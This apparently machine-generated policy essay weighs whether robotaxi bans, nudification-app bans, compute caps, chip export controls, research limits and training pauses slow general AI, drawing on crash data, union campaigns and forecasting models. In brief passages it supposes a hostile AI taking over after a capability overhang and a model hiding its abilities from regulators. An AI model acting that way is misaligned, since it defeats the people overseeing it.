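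Attackers face fewer physical obstacles in computer security than in biology. Once they have a working attack program, they need to do little more to cause harm, and they can copy it at almost no cost. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They were concerned that AI adds to attackers' capabilities by making sophisticated hacking cheaper and available to more people. Some of the signatories sell security services and may benefit from such warnings, but they also sell the models they were warning about.

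Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so an increase in hacking ability doesn't only help attackers. Which side gains more depends on who gets a capable model first and how quickly organisations install repairs. Hospitals and water companies often can't update their systems as fast as a software company can.

### AI and the mathematics of encryption

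Mathematical ability can be dangerous too, because cryptography relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

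Some of these findings are easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed, so experts have to examine the argument. A computer-checked proof helps only if it proves the right theorem.

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced more serious findings. They said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, and the companies consider them no immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the government and are moving their own systems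 to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

This is the clearest case of a general improvement in AI leading to a hazardous discovery. The models were not specialised code-breaking systems, and two laboratories reached such results independently, so luck is an unlikely explanation. It is unclear from the statement whether either company had given its model extra training in cryptography. Both companies test this ability before release, and skilled researchers directing a model towards a problem may get much more from it than an ordinary user would.

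Criminals have probably gained little so far, because the companies have published neither their methods nor the exact weaknesses. The companies have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But secrecy only works until another group makes the same discovery, and the companies note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Lasting protection requires replacing the vulnerable cryptography.

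### Driving technology in military vehicles and drones

Driverless vehicle technology initially moved from the military to civilian companies. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then held races for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team that won in 2005, later started the project that became Waymo.

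Some technology now moves from civilian to military use. Kodiak, a company that develops self-driving trucks, announced in December 2022 that it had won a Defense Department contract worth about $50 million to help automate army ground vehicles. Both kinds of vehicle need software that combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors, finds a safe route and avoids obstacles. Civilian demand also makes the sensors and small computers cheaper for any military that can buy them.

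An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human decisions, needs abilities beyond those of a self-driving car. Most military drones fly, so the ability to read lane markings and traffic lights doesn't help them. A robotaxi relies on detailed maps and can stop and ask for remote assistance, while a military vehicle may have to cross unmapped ground as an enemy jams its signals. Driving software can recognise people, but its developers train it to avoid them, and taxi journeys don't provide training in telling soldiers from civilians or deciding whether an attack is lawful.

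Self-driving companies therefore probably contribute most to supply convoys and unmanned ground vehicles, and much less to flying drones or target selection. Their counterfactual effect is smaller than their contribution, because defence companies and the armed forces also develop their own systems, and a city's ban on robotaxis would not affect that work.

Advances in one domain can add to dangerous capabilities with little help from general AI. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators should look for capabilities that people could turn into weapons wherever they arise, including in small specialised systems that run on ordinary hardware. It also proposes separate tests for particular dangerous tasks. This approach suits drones, since a small vision model may be able to follow a vehicle even if it can't hold a conversation.

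### Routes, evidence and safeguards by domain

Safeguards can apply at different points because the obstacles to causing harm differ. For biological tools, the security organisation NTI recommends managed access, in which developers check that users are legitimate and match their access to the risk. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) found in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* that researchers had done far more to evaluate biological risks than to develop practical ways to reduce them. RAND's researchers favour several layers of protection, from restricting access to screening orders for materials, because no single layer can stop everyone.

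| Domain | Route to danger | Strength of the evidence | Where a safeguard could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological design tools | Direct misuse of a specialised tool | Good that some tools can produce hazardous designs, weak on how much they help people cause harm | Training data, access to the tool, screening of orders for materials |
| General models used in biology | General gains in knowledge and reasoning | Strong that knowledge rises with capability; little or no clear uplift for laboratory novices using models from mid-2025 | Removing hazardous knowledge, filters, monitoring of users, laboratory supplies |
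| Computer security | General gains in coding and reasoning | Strong that ability has risen, moderate that ordinary coding progress caused it | Limited early access for defenders, monitoring, faster repairs |
| Cryptography | General gains in mathematics and coding | Strong that general models helped to find new weaknesses, weak on uplift because the methods are secret | Restricted access to findings, replacement of vulnerable cryptography |
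| Driving | Reuse of sensors and software in military vehicles | Moderate for ground vehicles, weak for flying drones and selecting targets | Export controls, military purchasing rules, limits on the weapons themselves |

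## Limits on deployment in one industry

A government worried about AI in one industry can ban the product there or set conditions that make it unprofitable. American cities and states have debated such restrictions on robotaxis for the past two years. The usual proposal would require a person in the driver's seat, so the company would have to pay for a driver as well as the self-driving technology.

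### Robotaxi limits and their stated aims

In July 2025, Boston councillors Erin Murphy and Henry Santana proposed keeping commercial autonomous vehicles out of the city until an advisory committee had studied their effects on traffic and employment. According to Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025), the committee would include four labour organisations, among them the Teamsters, a large transport workers' union. It would advise the mayor on whether to allow the vehicles, and any permit would require a "human safety operator" on board.

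Santana said the ordinance was meant to protect jobs from a "robotaxi takeover". Its full title, in the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*, also refers to safety, emergency crews and residents. Claims Journal (2025) reported that in October 2025 the councillor in charge of reviewing the ordinance said it needed more work before a vote.

State law keeps driverless taxis out of Boston. Massachusetts allows companies to test autonomous vehicles only with a licensed person inside (Associated Press, *Massachusetts Uber, Lyft drivers certify first statewide ride-hailing union amid automation fears*, 2026). In 2025, legislators considered two bills that would change the rules. S.2393, backed by the Teamsters, would require a safety driver in every self-driving vehicle (Lee, *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, 2025). H.3634 would allow robotaxis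 but require a driver in vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

In 2026, the governor's office tried instead to legalise driverless rides through a clause in an economic development bill. It dropped the clause that spring after union leaders objected, according to Boston Globe reporting relayed in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026).

Legislation in Washington State has also stalled. House Bill 1984 would forbid autonomous vehicles to carry passengers or goods without a human safety operator who can intervene, according to the Washington State Legislature's official analysis. Legislators reintroduced the bill in January 2026, but Legilist's *HB 1984* records no further progress. The Teamsters helped defeat a separate bill that would have allowed driverless vehicles in the state, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes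 on autonomous vehicle bills*.

Minneapolis came closer to a human-driver rule when its council voted 7–6 on October 1, 2026, to require a licensed "human monitor" in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, said it was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers' jobs, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. Waymo called it "a de facto ban". Mayor Jacob Frey agreed and vetoed it, and two weeks later the council fell short of the nine votes needed to override the veto, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares*.

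Washington, D.C. instead considered a bill that would allow robotaxis by 2028, cap them at 800 across all companies, and give ride-hailing drivers the right to organise, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. Collins (2026) reports in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* that the bill stalled in committee in November over jobs and public safety.

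Opponents sometimes object to the speed of change. PhillyVoice's *Waymo is a no-show at City Council hearing* (2026) reports that before a council hearing in Philadelphia, Councilmember Nicolas O'Rourke said technology companies wanted to learn from displacing drivers so that they could do it faster, and were trying to outpace policymakers. Even so, his complaint was mainly about how quickly people lose their jobs, and he did not mention how soon general AI might arrive.

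### Driverless trucks

Trucks have drawn broader opposition, partly because their accidents can be much worse. The table combines proposals described by Lee and in Teamsters Local 455's *Colorado Teamsters Demand Statewide Referendum on Driverless Trucks* (2026) and Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights*.

| State | Proposed rule | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| California | A human driver in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and 2024 |
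| Colorado | A public vote on requiring human operators in commercial vehicles over 26,000 pounds | Teamsters campaigned for it in March 2026, after Governor Jared Polis vetoed an earlier bill |
| Florida | A licensed human in every autonomous commercial vehicle | Before legislators in early 2026 |
| Kentucky | A licensed driver in every truck in an automated convoy | Before legislators in early 2026, as a reversal of a 2024 law |
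| New York | A human operator in autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds | In a Senate committee in early 2026 |

The sponsor of the New York bill, Pete Harckham, gave both of the usual reasons. He said automation threatened the livelihoods of nearly 80,000 truck and bus drivers in the state, and that a licensed driver on board would make everyone safer.

A union contract can also limit deployment without a new law. Until 2028, the Teamsters' contract with ABF Freight, which employs 7,000 truck drivers, bars the company from moving freight in autonomous vehicles without a union driver, according to Reason's *The Teamsters Want To Keep Transportation Costs Higher*.

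So far unions have been better at stopping permissive laws than at passing restrictive ones. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reports that bills to expand driverless vehicles had stalled in at least eight states between January and May 2026. Congress could undo much of this with the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override state laws on autonomous vehicles. A House panel advanced the bill in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

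### Europe's ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude pictures. The European Union's ban on them has applied since December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban addresses harm to the dignity and privacy of the people pictured.

The amendment to the AI Act that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. European lawmakers restricted one abusive use while giving many other AI companies more time to comply, which suggests they were not trying to slow AI as a whole.

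The ban probably has no measurable effect on general research. Developers of image models would do the same work without nudification customers, and the apps' revenue is tiny compared with what laboratories spend. The ban limits what people may offer and do with image models, but models with many legitimate uses can still edit photographs.

### Lost revenue and data

A ban on self-driving cars also takes very little revenue away from general AI research. Since Waymo loses money, keeping it out of an expensive new city could leave Alphabet with more cash for other AI work in the short run. If robotaxis later became very profitable, a ban across a large country would matter more.

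How much data a company loses depends on the wording of the rule. Requiring a human driver removes the savings on wages, but the company can still collect most of the data because a car can record the road just as well with a person behind the wheel. Washington, D.C. requires a safety driver, and Waymo had still driven over 300,000 test miles there by July 2026, according to FOX 5 DC. The Minneapolis ordinance wouldn't have changed Waymo's existing tests either, according to Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*.

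A complete ban would stop the recording of driving data in that city. This might delay safe driving on its streets, but it would have almost no effect on general AI, since in the experiments driving data had little benefit outside physical tasks.

### Where the cars, engineers and money go

A company that can't enter one city will usually try another. Waymo and its competitors had reached at least 15 metropolitan areas by October 2026, and Waymo's website listed 17 more upcoming markets, according to Mass Transit's *St. Paul seeks study of autonomous vehicles like Waymo*. Supporters of robotaxis often cite this when arguing against restrictions. Shelly Boshart Davis, an Oregon legislator, warned that investment would go elsewhere if the state didn't act quickly, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote* (2026). In Maryland, Waymo said it needed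 legal certainty before investing millions of dollars in its Baltimore operations, as CBS News' *Maryland lawmakers don't authorize driverless vehicles before legislative session ends* reports.

Both statements come from people who wanted the bills to pass, and neither is evidence that money moved. They also concern depots and local jobs, not research. Research can continue in places where passenger service is illegal. For example, Motional, a self-driving car company backed by Hyundai, has its headquarters in Boston. Moving depots from Portland to Phoenix would not change the pace of general AI progress.

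Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows what can happen to engineers and capital after a more serious setback. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the engineering work into driver assistance for its own cars. It soon dismissed about half of Cruise's remaining employees. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder who had resigned as chief executive in 2023, started a company to make household robots.

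Argo AI closed in October 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen stopped backing it. Ford hired about 550 of its former employees to develop driver assistance, and Argo's founders started a self-driving truck company. In both cases, many of the people whose next jobs are known went into other driving or robotics work. But these examples cover only the parent companies' plans and a few prominent founders, and some of the hundreds of other engineers may have joined general AI laboratories.

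Neither Argo nor Cruise closed directly because of a sector-wide ban. General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money Cruise would need. The suspension had made the competition harder by putting Cruise behind Waymo. A ban on every robotaxi company would also close off jobs at competitors, so more engineers might leave self-driving work altogether. General AI laboratories also have far more money for hiring in 2026 than they had when Argo closed.

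A simple equation shows how much displacement it would take to reverse the effect of a ban. Suppose a ban removes spending *B* from one place. A share *r* continues in driving elsewhere, a share *q* goes into general AI research, and the rest leaves AI. If a dollar of driving investment is worth *d* dollars of direct general research, the change in support for general research is:

*B*[*q* − (1 − *r*)*d*]

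For example, suppose a city's ban removes $100 million of investment and 80% of it goes to robotaxis in other cities. With Habryka's guess that *d* is a tenth, general research loses the equivalent of $2 million. If investors put more than $2 million of the $100 million directly into general AI, the ban speeds up general AI. For a worldwide ban, *r* would be zero and the threshold would rise to $10 million. Nobody has measured *q*, but these thresholds are low enough that a driving ban could easily either speed up or slow down general AI.

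### Investors' expectations and unused capability

Restrictions can also change what investors expect. Restrictions in a few cities mainly make robotaxis look less profitable. If investors saw them as the start of a wider political reaction, they might also lower their expectations for other AI products, which would slow general research. The growth of Waymo's network in 2026 suggests that local opposition hasn't yet driven away the company's investors.

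A ban can also create an overhang, a stock of capability that people aren't yet using. While a city bans robotaxis, companies improve them elsewhere. If the city later lifts its ban, it gets several years of improvement at once. METR roughly estimated that the time Tesla's software could drive without a person taking over doubled 0.6 times a year. At that rate, cars arriving after a three-year ban would go about 3.5 times as long between takeovers as the cars the city originally banned (2^(0.6×3) ≈ 3.5).

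Suddenly lifting a city's limits on robotaxis changes almost nothing for general AI, because the improvement has already happened, but it could be much harder on drivers. If robotaxis spread over ten years, drivers have time to retrain or retire. If a city delays them for eight years and then allows them without limits, many drivers may lose their jobs at once. A cap like the one proposed in Washington, D.C. would avoid some of this if the city raised it gradually.

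### What a robotaxi ban costs in crashes

Keeping robotaxis out could lead to more crash injuries and deaths if they are safer than the drivers they would replace. By September 2026, Waymo was reporting 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, according to a speaker at a Minneapolis hearing cited in Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*. The figure has been fairly stable, at 91% after 96 million miles, according to Reason's *The New Luddites Want To Pump the Brakes on Driverless Cars*, and 90% after 127 million, according to a Waymo spokesman. For crashes causing any injury, the reduction at 127 million miles was 81%.

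The comparison uses crashes per mile:

Reduction = 1 − (*W*/*M*) / (*H*/*N*)

*W* is the number of Waymo crashes of a given severity, and *M* is the number of miles its cars drove without anyone at the wheel. *H* and *N* are the same figures for human drivers. If human drivers had 10 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo had one over the same distance, the reduction would be 90%. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. It estimates the human rate from police records and traffic volumes in the cities where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also allows for minor injuries that people never report to the police.

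Waymo has an interest in the result. Lee, who has followed the company's data for years, reports that the traffic safety experts he consulted found Waymo's research credible. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers and has no stake in robotaxis, also found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers. Its president, David Harkey, described the evidence as "on a limited scale".

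There are better objections than the source of the data:

- **The choice of drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or racing. A robotaxi often replaces a sober professional, so the benefit of that particular ride may be smaller.
- **Empty miles.** Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California between July and September 2026 were without a passenger. If half of all miles are empty, an 80% reduction per mile becomes 60% per passenger mile, compared with people driving themselves. Human taxis also drive around empty, so the correction is smaller for them.
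- **Harm without a crash.** In a letter of July 8, 2026, the regulator noted a pattern of autonomous vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to KPBS. An ambulance that arrives late because of a stalled robotaxi doesn't appear in the crash rate. In December 2025, motionless Waymos also clogged San Francisco streets during a power cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban* (2026).
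- **Untested conditions.** Waymo has most of its experience in mapped cities with mild weather, so the figures may not hold on icy rural roads.

A single accident can be hard to interpret even when everyone agrees on the facts. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a large vehicle. The car braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before the collision, and the child was unhurt. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. The Teamsters later called for California to suspend Waymo's licence. Waymo's estimate depends on the human driver's assumed reaction time, and nobody can replay the event to check it.

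Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether Waymo's cars prevent them. Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or about 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven. Cars no safer than average would have about a 30% chance (e^−1.2) of covering 100 million miles without a death. The evidence that Waymo's cars prevent serious injuries is much stronger, and it would be surprising if the same cars had no effect on deaths.

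At their current scale, robotaxis save few lives. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in three months, or about 133 million a year at that pace. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 1.6 deaths over that annual distance. If Waymo's 94% reduction also applied to deaths, its cars would prevent about 1.5 deaths a year. With an 80% reduction and an allowance for empty miles, the number falls to about 0.5. A statewide ban would also increase the number of serious injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

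The more cars robotaxis would have replaced, the more deaths a ban on them would cause. If every car in the United States were 80% less likely to be in a fatal crash, more than 31,000 people a year would survive who now die. No robotaxi company could replace every car soon, so a temporary ban in one city would cause far fewer deaths than that. A permanent national ban might eventually cause nearly as many. In return, removing the whole driving industry for a year might delay general AI by about nine hours, based on the earlier calculation from chip purchases.

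Limits on deployment would hurt some people more than others. Rachel Tanenhaus, who coordinates disability access for the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called autonomous vehicles "a key to independence" for people whose disabilities limit their driving, according to Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026). Other disabled people need a driver's help to find the car or load a wheelchair, so whether limits would hurt or help disabled people overall depends partly on what services a company has to provide.

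### Grace's case for slowing AI

People who want AI to develop more slowly have to decide whether to support restrictions like these. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people worried about human extinction had dismissed slowing AI too quickly. She didn't commit to any particular measure, but thought the first guess about whether to try slowing AI should be "probably".

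Much of her case is historical. Societies often hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering, out of concern for safety or ethics. Her most striking example is a vaccine for strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Some of these restrictions were probably mistakes, but that doesn't weaken her point that economic pressure doesn't make every useful technology inevitable.

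She also answered the argument that careful countries or companies must race because others will. In her simple game, building a powerful AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds one alone takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a chance *p* that everybody loses 10. The expected payoffs are:

| | The other player builds | The other player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
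| You don't build | −10 | 0 |

Building is always better when *p* is below 0.45 and always worse when it is above 0.9. In between, each player should do what the other does, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a race makes sense only if the danger is low enough.

This reasoning gives little support to a robotaxi ban. Robotaxis carry almost no risk of destroying everyone, so *p* is close to zero and restraint has little such benefit. Grace also counted moving people and money from risky projects to safer ones as a way of slowing dangerous AI. A ban that sent engineers from Waymo to a laboratory building general models would do the opposite.

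### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised two objections to slowing AI in general. First, he argued that it could leave a larger overhang. If governments hold back powerful systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, somebody may later build a much more capable system in one jump, which would make it easier for a hostile AI to take over. Second, he argued that restrictions tend to penalise careful developers most. He imagined public pressure leading to limits on computing power that bind companies with safety teams, while less worried companies avoid the limits by describing their products as ordinary tools.

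The overhang objection is much weaker against a limit on one sector than against a pause in training. Robotaxis keep improving in other cities, and general models keep improving everywhere, so a driving ban does not hold back a large stock of general capability.

Shah's other objection does apply to cars. A rule requiring someone in the driver's seat would take away Waymo's main commercial advantage, but would not affect a competitor whose cars still need supervision, such as Tesla, which already uses safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The rule would therefore most hurt the company with the best published evidence that it can operate without safety drivers. Legislators could avoid this by basing permission for driverless operation on safety results.

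### Opposing superintelligence and defending robotaxis

The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* argues that AI companies should not be allowed to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but that cities should welcome self-driving cars because they could save many lives. It suggests that some people who attack Waymos are angry about AI-generated text and pictures, and target robotaxis because they are the form of AI within reach. Rejecting self-driving cars for that reason would be a mistake, like refusing a cure for cancer because AI discovered it.

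The two parts of this position are consistent if self-driving cars add little to general AI progress, as most of the evidence suggests. Someone who believed that robotaxis substantially hastened superintelligence would have to weigh the lives saved on the road against that danger. The essay doesn't discuss this possibility, but if limiting robotaxis would delay superintelligence by only hours or days, the danger would carry very little weight.

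Her view is not popular. In a September 2025 poll by The Argument, 41% of respondents wanted their city or town to ban self-driving cars and 28% wanted to allow them. Respondents' reasons were mostly about safety and trust.

### Political support and practice in regulation

Sector limits might still help slow general AI by changing politics. Few voters have an opinion about the size of a training run, but many have seen a driverless car or know someone who drives for a living. In Massachusetts, organised drivers persuaded the governor's office to drop a plan that large technology companies wanted. The drivers' union could eventually represent nearly 70,000 people. After that win, the drivers and their allies might be ready to support limits on other kinds of AI.

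Teamsters California's *Teamsters Call for CPUC to Suspend Waymo's Operating License Indefinitely* (February 2026) describes robotaxis as part of a "broader goal" of replacing skilled workers with AI. The union has 250,000 members in California, across dozens of industries. No group mainly concerned about superintelligence has comparable influence over state legislators.

Regulators would gain experience too. In October 2026, St. Paul's council voted 7–0 to study autonomous vehicles, including what data companies should report, before commercial service starts there. In Colorado, where Waymo now has more than 100 driverless taxis, legislators are working out how to ticket driverless cars, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026). California already requires companies to test with a safety driver before they can operate without one. Officials who have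 investigated incidents, suspended a permit and required evidence before each stage of a launch would have habits that are useful for regulating general AI.

Cities and states would still lack much of the knowledge they need to regulate general AI. A city can see when a driverless taxi blocks a fire engine, but it can't tell by watching whether a model can design a pathogen or hide its abilities. Local rules also may not last. More restrictions would strengthen the industry's case for a federal law that takes away states' power to regulate it, and that law could become a model for overriding state rules on general AI.

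The political coalition for limiting robotaxis may also not support broader limits on AI. At a union gathering before a council hearing in Cambridge, one driver said AI should help people do their jobs better and not replace them. A rule that guarantees a paid person in every car would meet that demand, and its supporters might then have no reason to oppose a larger language model. Lee worries that robotaxis could become common in Republican states and illegal in Democratic ones. Limits on AI could then become a partisan cause, which would make national legislation harder to pass.

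Opposition to robotaxis may also fade with experience. The Argument's poll found more support for them in the western United States, where many already operate. If a campaign for caution about general AI began by fighting robotaxis, its supporters could later change their minds about them, and its safety warnings could become harder to believe.

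## Limits on training, chips, research and release, and the exemptions they allow

A robotaxi ban affects general AI only through the money, data and skills that driving would have supplied. Governments can also directly restrict what laboratories need to build stronger models, or how they release finished ones. Some of these limits might slow general AI by months or years. But a rule strict enough to stop the next general model may also stop useful work on cars or medicines, so such rules usually include exemptions, which may allow general research to continue.

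### Caps on training computation

A computation cap forbids training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations. Regulators found this measure attractive when developers made progress mainly by enlarging pre-training, because that required huge quantities of chips and energy that regulators could track, and because the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do (Caputo, 2025). Size is a less reliable predictor now that developers also gain a lot from reinforcement learning and from giving models more time to reason.

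The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would set these limits worldwide, with the United States and China leading enforcement:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer needs approval, and inspectors can monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
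| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a slightly different text that explains how the middle band would work. Before training starts, the developer gives inspectors all the training code, an estimate of the total computation, and supervised access to the data. The run can go ahead if the inspectors neither reply nor ask for more time within 30 days. During training, they can request copies of the model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.

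The limits are very low by current standards. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected that ten notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Training each of those models would take at least a hundred times the compute the ban allows. People could keep using existing models, but laboratories couldn't train larger successors.

The best evidence that a cap would work comes from forecasts. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, merely slowing the growth of OpenAI's computing power delayed AI that can complete month-long tasks by four years. A cap would be much stricter. But their model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power, and a cap becomes weaker if algorithms keep improving anyway. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each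 year. After *n* years, a run at the cap would then match an older run of:

10²⁴ × 3ⁿ FLOP

Matching DeepSeek-R1, which used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would take about 15 months, and matching a run of 10²⁶ operations would take a little over four years. One large discovery could shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold.

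The same trend would make small groups of chips more dangerous. The draft requires anyone with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁴ in about four years, which is too slow to be much of a threat today. After two years of threefold annual improvement, the same chips could do in about five months what would take them four years today.

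### Export controls on chips

Export controls limit which countries can buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States restricts sales to China, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports three bills that would tighten its policy, according to Zvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The United States has far more computing power than China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that it has about nine times as much, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates roughly 16 times. Yet China's best models are only about six or seven months behind the best American ones.

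If computing power alone determined progress, and doubled every seven months as it had at OpenAI, a ninefold lead would equal about 22 months and a sixteenfold lead 28. The actual gap may be smaller, partly because national totals include chips that serve customers and don't measure the largest training run. Chinese laboratories also learn from American ones by training on the answers of American models and adopting techniques that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely.

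Export controls have probably held Chinese laboratories back, but these comparisons can't isolate the effect, since nobody knows how many chips China would otherwise have bought. Smuggling also weakens the controls. During a shortage, another customer will buy a chip that can't go to China. The controls may therefore affect who does general AI research more than how much gets done.

### Limits on research

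Since better algorithms can undo a cap on computation, the MIRI draft also restricts research. If Anyone Builds It lists the kinds it would cover:

- better methods for creating frontier models, or more efficient ones
- training spread across many locations, or designed for consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better or more efficient AI chips, and better ways of manufacturing them

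An international office would classify each activity as either banned or controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring. The ban would cover teaching and publishing as well as experiments. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but are necessary here. They think inspectors could enforce them through interviews and whistleblowers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work, though ideas are still much harder to detect than data centres.

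Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a milder approach that caps the share of a company's computing power going into research to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

On the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen explain how to check it:

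1. The company records every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person responsible, and the code and data.
2. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into categories such as capabilities research, safety research and serving customers.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't advance capabilities.
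4. An outside auditor checks the records.

Dean and Larsen admit that this basic procedure isn't strong enough, because a company could misclassify its research or rent chips elsewhere. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. Any work that makes models more capable counts towards the cap, including work that also makes them safer. Many projects will be hard to classify.

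In their example, the share of the company's computing power used for capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a similar plan in case automated AI research becomes too risky. One option is to move chips and skilled people into new applications of existing AI. Both plans would slow general research by shifting resources to industrial deployment, whereas a sector ban could slow it only by reducing deployment.

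That can work only if the cap holds, because a laboratory that serves more customers earns more money, and without a cap it could spend that money on research.

### Anthropic's delay and the 2 to 3 days

A training pause temporarily stops one or more training runs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its biggest run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. OpenAI used the pause to improve security and run more tests. It then released Astra even though the testers still couldn't tell whether the model was safe.

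Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30, 2026. It postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model's aims match what people want). According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, no security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

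The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) adds that the true delay is probably slightly longer. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues.

The structure of the group's model makes this clearer. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI can complete, with adjustments for changes in computing power and for AI's own contribution to research. Two of the relationships are:

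*E* = *C* × *S*  and  d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × *R*

*E* is the effective amount of training, *C* is the computing power used for training and *S* is the efficiency of the software. *R* is research effort, which combines how many experiments researchers can run with how well they choose them. β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. In most of the group's simulations, most of the progress towards artificial general intelligence comes from software.

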